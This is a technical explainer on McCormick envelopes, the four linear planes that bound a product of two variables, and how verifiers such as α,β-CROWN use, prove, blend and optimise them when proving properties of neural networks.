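# McCormick envelopes: linear bounds on products of two variables in neural network verification

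## What a network verifier has to do with a product

Neural network verification is the study of methods for proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a region, not just the tested ones. A proof might establish that no slight change to a photograph alters its label, or that a learned controller always brings a robot back to rest. Most verifiers replace each nonlinear step with simpler functions that bound it from below and above, and reason about those instead of the network's exact behaviour. When the step multiplies two quantities that both change with the input, the usual replacement is the McCormick relaxation, a set of four planes, two below the product and two above. The verifier uses these planes as part of a larger procedure, which starts from a single inequality.

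### The verification problem

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one of the leading verifiers, states the task as proving that F(x) > 0 for all x in a box. A box is the set of all points whose coordinates each lie in a given range [l, u], which has width u - l. F usually encodes the property to be proved as well as the network.

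For an image classifier, F is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The box contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε, the perturbation radius. If the margin stays positive over the whole box, no image in it gets a different label. In control, F can be the drop in an energy-like function V from one time step to the next. If V is zero at the rest point, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step, the system settles at the rest point. The controller and V may be separate networks, and F contains both.

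Testing cannot settle such a question. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so allowing just two values per pixel gives 2^784 images. Computing the exact minimum of F is also impractical because the problem is NP-complete, as Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. Verifiers therefore compute a lower bound, a number that the true minimum cannot fall below. A positive lower bound proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because the property may be false or the bound may be loose.

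A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness is essential but easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound. It is harder to compute bounds tight enough to prove true properties while keeping the computation small enough to allow thousands of attempts. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN, typically begins with a gradient search for a counterexample. If the search finds none, the program computes one bound over the whole box. If that bound is inconclusive, it splits the box into smaller parts and bounds each one separately.

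### Intervals

Bounding works on a computation graph, a diagram without loops in which each node performs one elementary operation and each arrow carries a result to the next node. Li and colleagues give the example f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, where ReLU is the activation function max(0, z). Its graph has four operations: multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply ReLU, and add 3.

Interval bound propagation computes a range for every node from the ranges of its inputs. If x lies in [0, 2], then 2x lies in [0, 4], 2x − 1 in [−1, 3], the ReLU's output in [0, 3] and f(x) in [3, 6]. That is already a proof that f is positive on this box. Each operation has its own rule:

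- For a weighted sum, the lower end takes the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. The upper end does the reverse.
- ReLU never decreases, so it suffices to apply it to both ends.
- For a product xy, compute the four corner products (each end of x's range times each end of y's) and take the smallest and the largest.

The corner rule works because xy is linear in x when y is fixed. A linear function on an interval reaches its maximum and minimum at the endpoints, so we can move x to an endpoint without losing the extreme value of xy, and then do the same with y.

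Intervals need only two numbers per neuron, and computing them takes about as much computation as running the network. But they discard every connection between quantities. If x lies in [−1, 1], the rule for sums puts x − x in [−2, 2], because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. These losses accumulate from layer to layer. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested an ordinarily trained transformer that classified the sentiment of film reviews with 82.0% accuracy. Using intervals, they could certify only 0.6% of the test set against an attacker who could swap one word for a synonym.

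One remedy is to retrain the network, though this doesn't help someone who has to verify it as it stands. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) describes training networks to minimise the interval bound on their error, which makes the intervals much tighter. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, this kind of training raised the certified share to 76.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell to 78.7%.

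### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps dependencies between variables that interval bounds lose. It bounds each operation by linear functions of its inputs and substitutes these functions into one another, usually from the output back to the input. It computes numerical bounds only at the end.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the DeepPoly verifier, work through a network small enough to follow by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ both range over [−1, 1]. The first layer computes

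a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, then p = max(0, a) and q = max(0, b).

The second layer computes

s = p + q and d = p − q.

Both a and b range over [−2, 2]. ReLU bends at 0, so no single line matches it on this range. The line through its end points lies above it, which gives p ≤ 0.5a + 1. The constant 0 lies below it, which gives p ≥ 0. The same bounds hold for q in terms of b.

To bound s from above, put in the upper bounds for p and q:

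s ≤ (0.5a + 1) + (0.5b + 1) = 0.5a + 0.5b + 2.

When we write a and b in terms of the inputs, the x₂ terms cancel and s ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3 on the box. Interval bounds give 4 because they add the largest p to the largest q. But p reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and q reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1, so they cannot both be 2 at the same point. The substitution accounts for this, but its bound is still loose because the true maximum of s is 2.

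The lower bound on d shows what to do with a minus sign. Since q enters d = p − q with coefficient −1, d is small when q is large, and a valid lower bound has to use the *upper* bound on q:

d ≥ 0 − (0.5b + 1) = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1.

Under the sign rule, a verifier computing a lower bound replaces each quantity that has a positive coefficient with its lower linear bound, and each quantity that has a negative coefficient with its upper linear bound. For an upper bound, it swaps the two.

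The end result is a linear function of the input, which can be minimized over a box without search. Each coordinate independently takes the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and the upper end if it is negative. In the example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so d ≥ −2.

Singh and colleagues end the network with two class scores, o₁ = max(0, s) + max(0, d) + 1 and o₂ = max(0, d), and want to prove that o₁ > o₂. Bounding the scores separately isn't enough, because o₁ can be as low as 1 and o₂ as high as 2, which gives a lower bound of −1 on the difference. If o₁ − o₂ is treated as one more node, max(0, d) cancels and leaves max(0, s) + 1, which is at least 1.

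| Quantity | True range | Intervals throughout | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [0, 3] |
| d | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| o₁ − o₂ | [1, 3] | [−1, 7] | [1, 4] |

The cancellation depends on the order in which nodes are processed. Xu and colleagues, who extended the method from simple layered networks to any computation graph, process a node only after every node that uses its result, so that all of its coefficients have been added up. Their soundness proof starts from the trivial statement that the output is at least itself. Each step replaces one term with something no larger, so the inequality still holds when only the inputs are left.

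### Why one lower and one upper function

ReLU has two natural lower bounds on a range that straddles 0, the constant 0 and the line a. Keeping both would be more accurate, but if p and q each had two lower bounds, s = p + q would have four, one for each combination. Singh and colleagues point out that a sum with n positive terms would have 2^n, and the next layer would combine those again. A product also has two lower planes, so a sum of 64 products would have 2^64 candidate lower bounds, about 18 billion billion.

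Verifiers in this family therefore keep exactly one lower and one upper linear function per operation. A backward pass then only has to update one coefficient per quantity, and its running time is comparable to that of an ordinary gradient computation, according to Li and colleagues. However, someone or some algorithm has to choose which lower function to keep.

The planes for a product need the ranges of both factors, just as the linear bounds for ReLU used the ranges of a and b. Within this method, running a separate backward pass for every intermediate quantity gives the tightest ranges, but this is slow in a large network. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), DeepPoly ran 9.54 times slower than plain intervals on an MNIST task with 750,000 queries. A common compromise, CROWN-IBP, computes the intermediate ranges with intervals and runs a backward pass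 only for the final output.

Linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals, but not always. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) compares the two on recurrent models, which read text one token at a time. On two training runs of a Mamba-type model, plain intervals certified 46.0% and 51.0%, while CROWN-IBP certified 9.0% both times. A linear bound can be looser than an interval even for ReLU. Over [−2, 2], the lower line a drops to −2, although ReLU is never negative and its interval starts at 0. Xu and colleagues note that always using the constant 0 as the lower line avoids this and makes the linear bounds for ReLU provably tighter than intervals. A poorly chosen plane loosens the bounds on a product in the same way.

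### Which multiplications are a problem

Networks consist largely of multiplications, but most of them need no relaxation. In a standard layer, one factor is a weight, which is fixed after training, so the product is linear in the other factor. The expression 3x, for example, is its own lower and upper bound. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that linear bound propagation adds no error on a composition of linear functions, however long.

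A product term, or bilinear term, is x times y where both x and y vary with the network's input. It is not linear. A linear function's value at the midpoint between two points is the average of its values at those points. The product xy equals 0 at (0, 0) and 4 at (2, 2), but it equals 1 at the midpoint (1, 1), while the average is 2. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) identified such products as one of the main obstacles to verifying transformers, since the feed-forward networks that earlier verifiers handled do not contain them.

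A multiplication counts as a product term when the proof allows both factors to vary. Xu and colleagues also bounded how much small changes in a network's *weights* can change its training loss. In that problem, weights and activations both vary, so a weight times an activation is a product term even in the simplest network.

With ordinary inputs, product terms occur in the attention layers of transformers, the gates of recurrent networks such as LSTMs, SwiGLU layers (which multiply two signals computed from the same input), and polynomial layers. They also occur in physical constraints attached to a network, such as the power-flow equations of an electricity grid.

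Take a product term whose factors have the ranges

x in [−1, 3] and y in [0, 2].

The four corner products are (−1)(0) = 0, (−1)(2) = −2, (3)(0) = 0 and (3)(2) = 6, so the interval rule puts xy in [−2, 6]. If x and y can vary independently, no tighter interval is valid, because the product attains both ends.

Inside a network, the two factors rarely vary independently. Suppose both depend on a single input t in [−1, 1], with x = 2t + 1. If y = 1 + t, x and y have the ranges given above, and their product is 2t² + 3t + 1, which never falls below −0.125. If y = 1 − t, the ranges are the same, but the product is −2t² + t + 1, which never rises above 1.125. The interval rule returns [−2, 6] in both cases because it uses only the ranges. A plane that bounds the product is written in terms of x and y, so the backward pass can replace them with their expressions in t.

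## Writing down the four planes around a product

Each of the four planes comes from multiplying two distances. If x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y lies in [l_y, u_y], the distances x − l_x, u_x − x, y − l_y and u_y − y are never negative, and neither is the product of any two of them. The distances to the two lower ends give

(x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0.

Expanding the left side and moving everything except xy to the right gives

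xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

The ends of the ranges are constants, so the right side is linear in x and y and gives a lower plane. Each of the four ways to pair a distance in x with a distance in y yields one plane. The last column of the table lists these planes for the box used above, with x in [−1, 3] and y in [0, 2].

| Starting inequality | Plane | On the example box |
|---|---|---|
| (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y | xy ≥ −y |
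| (u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y | xy ≥ 2x + 3y − 6 |
| (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y | xy ≤ 2x − y + 2 |
| (u_x − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y | xy ≤ 3y |

If both distances are measured from the lower bounds, or both from the upper bounds, xy has a plus sign in the expanded product, so the plane lies below xy. If one distance is measured from a lower bound and the other from an upper bound, xy has a minus sign, so the plane lies above xy.

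Here are the values at the four corners and the centre:

| (x, y) | xy | −y | 2x + 3y − 6 | 2x − y + 2 | 3y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 6 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

Each plane matches the product along two edges, and therefore at three corners. At the fourth corner it misses by 8, the product of the two widths. For example, the plane −y equals xy wherever x = −1 or y = 0, because the gap between them is (x + 1)y, and one of those factors is then zero.

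If x and y vary independently, the planes cannot improve on the interval [−2, 6]. They can help when x and y are related, as in the two earlier examples, where both depend on a single input t. With x = 2t + 1 and y = 1 + t, the lower planes become −t − 1 and 7t − 1. The larger of the two is smallest at t = 0, where both equal −1, so the lower bound rises from −2 to −1 (the true minimum is −0.125). With y = 1 − t instead, the upper planes become 5t + 3 and 3 − 3t. The smaller of the two never exceeds 3, so the upper bound falls from 6 to 3 (the true maximum is 1.125). Each result uses both planes of a pair. With only one lower plane, the first bound would be −2 or −8, depending on which plane the verifier kept.

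### Testing a plane at the corners

A verifier that uses some other plane must check that the plane is sound, and checking the four corners of the box is enough. A plane ax + by + c lies on or below xy everywhere on the box exactly when it does so at the four corners.

The proof uses the gap xy − ax − by − c. The gap is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so its smallest value on the box is at a corner, as in the interval rule for products. If the gap is nonnegative at all four corners, it is therefore nonnegative on the whole box. The converse holds because the corners belong to the box. The same argument with the signs reversed works for an upper plane.

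The plane x + y − 3 is −4, −2, 0 and 2 at the corners of the example box, in the order of the table. The product is 0, −2, 0 and 6 at the same corners, so the plane is a sound lower bound. The plane equals the product at (−1, 2) and (3, 0), so raising it by any amount would make it unsound.

Shi and colleagues used derivatives to prove the corner test, then used the test to search for the best single plane, which they defined as the sound plane with the smallest average gap. The test replaces a check at infinitely many points with four inequalities, which made the search solvable by hand. The best lower plane and the best upper plane are both McCormick planes.

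### Why no convex bound is tighter

The pointwise maximum of the two lower planes is convex, because the maximum of linear functions always is. It is also the convex envelope of xy on the box, meaning that no convex function below xy on the box is higher at any point.

To see why, cut the box in two along the diagonal from (l_x, u_y) to (u_x, l_y). The lower-left triangle has corners (l_x, l_y), (u_x, l_y) and (l_x, u_y), and the plane l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y equals xy at all three. Now let g be any convex function that stays below xy. Every point of the triangle is a weighted average of its corners, and we can bound g there in three steps:

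1. Because g is convex, its value at the point is at most the weighted average of its values at the corners.
2. Because g is below xy, that average is at most the weighted average of the corner products.
3. Because the plane is linear and equals xy at the corners, the average of the corner products is the height of the plane at the point.

So g cannot exceed the plane in this triangle. The same argument works in the upper-right triangle with the other lower plane. Therefore g never exceeds the larger of the two planes.

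Replacing y with −y negates xy and turns the upper planes into lower ones, so the smaller of the two upper planes is the concave envelope.

Linderoth (2004), in *A Simplicial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Solving Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs*, credits the formula for the convex envelope to Al-Khayyal and Falk (1983), in *Jointly Constrained Biconvex Programming*, and its extension to the concave envelope to later work by Al-Khayyal. Linderoth also describes the envelopes geometrically. The four points on the surface z = xy above the corners of the box are the vertices of a tetrahedron, and the four planes are its faces. At any point in the box, the lower envelope is the smallest weighted average of the corner products, over all weights that average the corners to that point, and the upper envelope is the largest. At the centre of the example box, equal weights on (−1, 2)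 and (3, 0) give the lower value, −1, and equal weights on (−1, 0) and (3, 2) give the upper value, 3.

The theorem assumes we know only that x and y lie in the box. If they are confined to part of it, tighter convex bounds can exist. Linderoth shows that on the half of the unit square where y ≤ x, the convex envelope is y²/(1 + y − x). Its worst error is 1/16, compared with 1/4 for the lower planes on the full square. But this bound is curved, so linear bound propagation cannot use it directly.

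### The error of each plane

The derivation already contains the relaxation error. Since (x − l_x)(y − l_y) is exactly xy minus the first lower plane, it is also the distance between them. Let s be the position of x within its range, rescaled so that s = 0 at l_x and s = 1 at u_x, and let t now stand for the position of y in the same way. Write W for the product of the two widths. The errors are then:

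- stW for the lower plane l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y
- (1 − s)(1 − t)W for the lower plane u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y
- s(1 − t)W for the upper plane u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y
- (1 − s)tW for the upper plane l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y

The error formulas depend on the widths of the box but not on its location. Moving the example box to x in [100, 104] and y in [50, 52] makes the products thousands of times larger but leaves every error unchanged.

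With both lower planes kept, the error at each point is the smaller of stW and (1 − s)(1 − t)W. Their product is s(1 − s) · t(1 − t) · W², which is at most W²/16 because s(1 − s) and t(1 − t) are each at most 1/4. The smaller of the two is therefore at most W/4. The error is largest at the centre, where both equal W/4.

The mean error over the box is W/12. When s + t ≤ 1, st is the smaller of the two factors, and its integral over that triangle is 1/24. The other triangle contributes the same amount by symmetry. Using a single plane raises the mean error to W/4, because s and t each average 1/2. Its error reaches W at the opposite corner.

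| Lower planes kept | Worst error | Mean error | Worst on the example box | Mean on the example box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | W/4 | W/12 | 2 | 0.67 |
| One | W | W/4 | 8 | 2 |

The upper planes have the same figures. The means weight every point of the box equally, but a network's values of x and y may cluster anywhere in it, including near the corner where a single plane is least accurate.

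### Where the planes came from

The relaxation is much older than neural network verification. *Computability of global solutions to factorable nonconvex programs* (McCormick, 1976) addresses global optimisation, the problem of finding the lowest point of a function that may have many separate valleys. The method replaces the function with a convex one that lies below it. A convex function has no separate valleys, so its minimum is easy to find, and that minimum is a lower bound on the original function. If the bound for a region is higher than a value already found elsewhere, the search can skip that region.

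The method applies to "factorable" functions, which *Multivariate McCormick relaxations* (Tsoukalas and Mitsos, 2014) describes as finite combinations of sums, products and a library of one-variable functions. A computation graph made of those operations is equivalent to a factorable function.

McCormick (1985), in *Global Solutions to Factorable Nonlinear Optimization Problems Using Separable Programming Techniques*, gives an example of minimising a function that contains the product sin(x₁) · exp(−x₂/2), with both variables between 0 and 10. The sine lies in [−1, 1] and the exponential in [e⁻⁵, 1]. McCormick gets one lower bound on the product by multiplying the two factors' distances from their lower ends, and another by multiplying their distances from their upper ends, then takes the larger bound. The sine and the exponential are still curved, so he replaces them with convex bounds.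 The resulting convex function and the original both have their minimum at x₂ = 0, with x₁ ≈ 4.66 for the convex function and x₁ ≈ 4.71 for the original.

That last step can lose accuracy because McCormick's general rule substitutes the bounds on the factors into each plane separately. Tsoukalas and Mitsos illustrate this with z² times z, for z in [−2, 2]. Let x = z² and y = z, so x lies in [0, 4] and the lower planes are −2x and 2x + 4y − 8. At z = 0, the best convex and concave bounds on z² are 0 and 4, so the method allows any x from 0 to 4. The first plane is lowest at x = 4 and the second at x = 0. Both minima are −8, so McCormick's rule gives −8, even though x cannot be 4 and 0 at once. Tsoukalas and Mitsos use the same x in both planes. Both planes equal −4 at x = 2, and at any other x one of them is higher, so the bound rises to −4, closer to the true product of 0. They prove that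 their rule is never looser than McCormick's.

In 2020, Shi and colleagues introduced two of the planes, one lower and one upper, to transformer verification. They derived them independently and did not cite McCormick. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues lists all four planes and calls them McCormick envelopes.

### Unusual ranges and rounding

The planes are sound only inside the box. At x = −2 and y = 1, just outside the example box, the product is −2 but the lower plane −y equals −1, which is above the product. A mistake in computing the range of either factor can therefore make the proof unsound, even if the plane formulas are correct.

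If the range of one factor, say x, has zero width, then x is a constant k and the product is ky. All four planes equal ky when x = k, but they still contain an x term, which a backward pass would replace with linear bounds that may be loose, so it is safer to treat the operation as multiplication by a constant. Code that uses the rescaled positions s and t also needs this special case, because computing them requires dividing by the widths.

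Ranges can be infinite when an earlier operation has no finite bound. Each plane uses one end of x's range and one end of y's, and it is usable only if both are finite. If only u_x is infinite, one lower and one upper plane remain. If u_x and u_y are both infinite, only the lower plane l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y remains. No upper plane can exist in that case, because xy eventually exceeds every linear function as x and y increase together. If x is unbounded in both directions and y is not constant, there are no planes. A program should check for these cases before it applies the formulas. In floating-point arithmetic, zero times infinity produces "not a number", and testing whether that value is at or below 0 returns false. Code that reports "verified" unless the bound is at or below 0 would then report "verified" without a valid bound.

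Ordinary rounding is a subtler problem. The coefficients of x and y are copies of range ends, so only calculating the constant term can introduce a rounding error. In standard double precision, 0.1 times 0.1 comes out slightly larger than the exact product of the two stored numbers. If l_x and u_y are both 0.1, the upper plane that subtracts l_x u_y is too low by a little under 10⁻¹⁸, and the true product exceeds it at a corner. Rounding the constant down for lower planes and up for upper planes fixes this, but the ranges and every later substitution also need outward rounding. Linderoth notes that a floating-point computation gives a mathematically rigorous guarantee only if it uses interval methods, which round outwards.

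### Division

A quotient x/y needs a different approach, because the corner test fails for it. With x fixed, x/y is curved in y, so it can cross a plane between two corners. For example, when x lies in [−1, 3] and y in [1, 2], the plane x − 1.5y + 1.5 is at or below x/y at all four corners, but at (3, 1.5) the plane equals 2.25 and the quotient is 2.

Shi and colleagues avoid this by writing x/y as xr, where r = 1/y. The reciprocal depends only on y and is convex for positive y, so the straight line between its end points is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. They use the tangent at the midpoint. The usual four planes then bound the product xr.

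In the example, r lies in [0.5, 1], and one of the lower planes for xr is 0.5x − r + 0.5. Since r has a negative coefficient, the sign rule calls for its upper bound, the line 1.5 − 0.5y. Substituting it gives

x/y ≥ 0.5x + 0.5y − 1.

This plane equals the quotient at three corners and is sound on the whole box.

The range of y must exclude 0, or the reciprocal has no finite bound. Even when y is always positive, its computed lower bound can fall below 0. In softmax, the operation that turns a transformer's attention scores into weights summing to 1, the denominator is a sum of exponentials. A tangent to the exponential e^z is a valid lower bound, but it can be negative at the low end of the range of z. Shi and colleagues avoid this by choosing a tangent point d less than one unit above the lower end l. The tangent is e^d(z − d + 1), which is positive at z = l exactly when d < l + 1.

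Bounding the quotient through the reciprocal adds the error in bounding 1/y to the error of the product. Tsoukalas and Mitsos bound the quotient directly as a function of two variables, and their bounds are at least as tight and often tighter.

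## Choosing and optimising one lower and one upper plane

Linear bound propagation keeps one lower and one upper plane per product to avoid an exponential number of candidate bounds. For the same reason, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) rules out directly using the larger of the two lower planes.

A linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, can keep all four planes. It treats z = xy as a separate variable, with the planes as four constraints on z. A sum of 64 products then needs 64 extra variables and 256 constraints instead of 2^64 candidates. However, the solver has to handle the whole network at once and run again for every intermediate range. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, explain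 that modern verifiers avoid this because, with exactly one lower and one upper linear bound per operation, backward substitution gives the same result as a linear-program solver under mild conditions and is much faster.

A single lower plane has three times the mean error of the pair. How much this extra error loosens the final bound depends on which plane the verifier keeps.

### Both lower planes leave the same volume

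The lower plane l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y equals xy along the two edges that meet at the corner (l_x, l_y), so we call it the low-corner plane. The high-corner plane, u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y, equals xy along the two edges that meet at (u_x, u_y). On the example box, where x is in [−1, 3] and y is in [0, 2], the low-corner plane is −y and the high-corner plane is 2x + 3y − 6.

In their 2020 transformer paper, Shi and colleagues looked for the sound plane with the smallest volume between it and the product. Since the product itself is fixed, this is the plane ax + by + c with the largest integral over the box,

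V = (W/2) · [a(l_x + u_x) + b(l_y + u_y) + 2c],

where W is again the product of the two widths. Their proof runs as follows:

1. The best plane touches xy somewhere, because otherwise raising c would increase V. The gap between xy and the plane is smallest at a corner, and every corner lies on the edge x = l_x or the edge x = u_x. The plane therefore touches xy on one of these edges.
2. Suppose it touches at (l_x, y₀). Along that edge the gap is (l_x − b)(y − y₀), which is negative on one side of y₀ unless b = l_x. With b = l_x, the plane matches xy along the whole edge, and c = −a l_x.
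3. On the opposite edge, x = u_x, the gap is now (u_x − l_x)(y − a). It is nonnegative for every y in the range only if a ≤ l_y. Since V increases with a, the best value is a = l_y, which gives the low-corner plane.
4. If the plane touches on the edge x = u_x instead, the same steps give b = u_x and a = u_y, which is the high-corner plane.

In both cases V = (W/2)(l_x u_y + u_x l_y), or −8 on the example box. Shi and colleagues note the tie and "simply adopt the first one", the low-corner plane. The two upper planes also tie, and they use u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y. *3DVerifier* (2022), on verifying networks that classify three-dimensional point clouds, follows their derivation and uses the same lower plane. The worked example in the α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues also uses the low-corner plane, but with the other upper plane, l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y.

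The tie also follows from the fact that the average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre. Both lower planes equal xy at the corners (l_x, u_y) and (u_x, l_y). The centre is midway between these corners, so both planes have the same value there, which is −1 on the example box.

This argument also shows that the proof misses some planes. The plane x + y − 3, the example for the corner test, equals xy at the same two corners and has the same volume. It is excluded by the assumption in step 2 that y₀ lies strictly between the ends of the edge. If the plane touches at a corner, the gap has to be nonnegative on only one side of y₀, so b can take other values. The maximum volume is still correct, but a family of planes attains it.

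So volume gives no reason to prefer the low-corner plane. Fixing it in advance also makes the bound depend on the signs of the factors, because negating both leaves xy unchanged but swaps the low and high corners. The scores in an attention layer are sums of products of two computed signals, called queries and keys. Flipping the sign of every weight that produces them would leave the network's function unchanged, but a verifier with a fixed choice would switch to the other plane and might certify a different radius.

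### The rest of the expression decides

When the backward pass reaches a product xy, the expression the verifier has to bound usually also includes terms in x and y from other paths through the network. The table gives the lower bounds for three expressions on the example box.

| Expression | With −y | With 2x + 3y − 6 | With x + y − 3 | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | −2 | −8 | −4 | −2 |
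| xy − 2x − 3y | −14 | −6 | −10 | −6 |
| xy − x − y | −7 | −7 | −3 | −3 |

Each of the three planes gives the best bound for a different expression, and that bound is exact. All three expressions contain the same product on the same box, so a rule that uses only the ranges of x and y cannot select the best plane for all three.

The pattern arises because the three planes have the same height at the centre of the box. The minimum of a linear function over a box is its height at the centre minus, for each variable, half the width of that variable's range times the absolute value of the slope in that variable. The planes can therefore give different minima only because their slopes differ, and the slopes that matter are those after the other terms of the expression are added.

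For xy − x − y, the height at the centre is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, and the half-widths are 2 for x and 1 for y. Replacing xy with −y leaves −x − 2y, whose slopes lower the minimum by 2 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 4, so the bound is −7. Replacing it with 2x + 3y − 6 leaves x + 2y − 6, which also gives −7. Replacing it with x + y − 3 cancels the slopes, so the bound stays at −3. For xy − 2x − 3y, the high-corner plane, 2x + 3y − 6, cancels the slopes instead.

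### Mixing weights

The plane x + y − 3 is the average of −y and 2x + 3y − 6. In their 2024 paper on GenBaB, a splitting method, Shi and colleagues allow any such blend and let the verifier choose the proportions. A mixing weight α between 0 and 1 blends the two lower planes:

xy ≥ [αl_y + (1 − α)u_y] x + [αl_x + (1 − α)u_x] y − αl_x l_y − (1 − α)u_x u_y.

A separate weight α′, also between 0 and 1, blends the upper planes:

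xy ≤ [α′u_y + (1 − α′)l_y] x + [α′l_x + (1 − α′)u_x] y − α′l_x u_y − (1 − α′)u_x l_y.

On the example box the lower blend is

2(1 − α)x + (3 − 4α)y − 6(1 − α).

Setting α = 1 gives the plane −y, α = 0 gives 2x + 3y − 6, and α = ½ gives x + y − 3. The plane's height at the corners (−1, 2) and (3, 0) is the same for every α, so changing α tilts the plane about the line through those two points.

Every blend is sound. Since xy is at least each lower plane, α times xy is at least α times the low-corner plane, and (1 − α) times xy is at least (1 − α) times the high-corner plane. Adding the two inequalities shows that xy is at least the blend. The argument fails if either weight is negative. With α = 1.25, for example, the blended plane would have height 2 at the corner (−1, 0), where the product is 0.

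The mean error is W/4 for every α, because the volume never changes. The worst error is W times the larger of α and 1 − α, so the equal blend halves it, from 8 to 4 on the example box. That makes α = ½ a cautious default, but not always a good one. For xy alone, it gives a bound of −4, while the low-corner plane gives the exact bound.

To find better weights, the verifier treats the final bound as a function of them and climbs it by gradient ascent:

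1. Give every mixing weight a starting value.
2. Run the backward pass and compute the final lower bound.
3. Differentiate that bound with respect to every weight. Machine-learning libraries do this automatically, as they do when training a network.
4. Move each weight a small step in the direction that raises the bound, keeping it between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the bound is positive or time runs out.

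For xy − x − y, the bound is 8α − 7 when α is at most ½ and 1 − 8α when it is larger, so it peaks at −3 when α is ½. Suppose α starts at 0.2, where the bound is −5.4, and each step adds 0.02 times the derivative. The derivative is 8, so the first step moves α to 0.36 and raises the bound to −4.12. The second moves α to 0.52, just past the peak, and raises the bound to −3.16. The derivative there is −8, so a third step would return α to 0.36, and getting closer to −3 requires smaller steps.

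All of these numbers are valid lower bounds, even if the search has not converged, so the verifier can stop at any point and keep the best bound it has found. Liu and colleagues use Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, to minimise log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the lower bound on the margin, and stop as soon as m is positive.

One way to keep a parameter within its limits is to pass an unrestricted number through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, and scale the result to the permitted range. Kern and colleagues do this to tune the slopes of bounds on activation functions. In their tests, this verified at least as many images as tuning the slopes directly.

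The general idea is older than its use on McCormick planes. PROVER, the verifier in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), computes five candidate lower planes and five upper planes for each neuron, combines them linearly, and tunes the coefficients to tighten the final bound. The paper explains that this helps because planes that are not the best for their own neurons can give a more precise result for the whole network, as the table above illustrates.

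### What the best blend can achieve

For a single product, tuning recovers everything that the verifier lost by keeping one plane. Suppose the expression is xy plus some linear terms. A linear program with both lower planes looks for the point where the larger plane, plus those terms, is lowest. At any given point, the larger plane is also the highest value that a blend can reach there, because α can be set to 0 or 1. We can therefore write the two procedures as

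- linear program: the minimum over points of the maximum over α,
- best blend: the maximum over α of the minimum over points.

A maximum of minima can be smaller than the corresponding minimum of maxima. The two are equal, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, if the function is linear in each argument when the other is fixed and both arguments range over closed, bounded, convex sets. Both conditions hold here, because the blend is linear in x and y for fixed α and linear in α for fixed x and y, and the sets are a box and the interval [0, 1]. So the best blend gives exactly the bound of the two-plane linear program.

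The result also holds when x and y are linear functions of the network's input, since the blend is then linear in the input. In the earlier example with x = 2t + 1 and y = 1 + t, keeping both lower planes gave a bound of −1. The blend is (7 − 8α)t − 1, so α = 7/8 removes t and a single plane also gives −1. Tuning α cannot close the gap to the true minimum of −0.125, because even the two planes together give only −1.

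The same theorem shows that blends are the only planes worth considering, so searching over one number is enough even though a plane has three coefficients. Any sound lower plane lies on or below the convex envelope, which is the larger of the two McCormick planes at each point. So at every point, some blend is at least as high as the sound plane. By the minimax theorem, a single blend is then at least as high everywhere on the box, and replacing the sound plane with that blend never loosens the bound.

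### Many products and moving ranges

The argument extends to any number of products if their factors are exact linear functions of the input and the network only adds the products together afterwards. For a fixed input, the bound is then jointly linear in all the weights. Minimising over the input gives a minimum of linear functions, which is concave in the weights, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global. The verifier has to tune the weights together because the slopes that each plane should cancel include those of all the other planes.

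These conditions fail in real networks when the result of one product enters another nonlinear operation. Let w = xy − x − y, and let the next layer multiply w by a separate quantity v. The plane that bounds wv has a slope in w that depends on the second product's mixing weight. When the backward pass replaces w with its bound, it multiplies that slope by terms containing the first product's mixing weight. The final bound then contains products of the two weights, so it may not be concave, and gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum that is not the global maximum.

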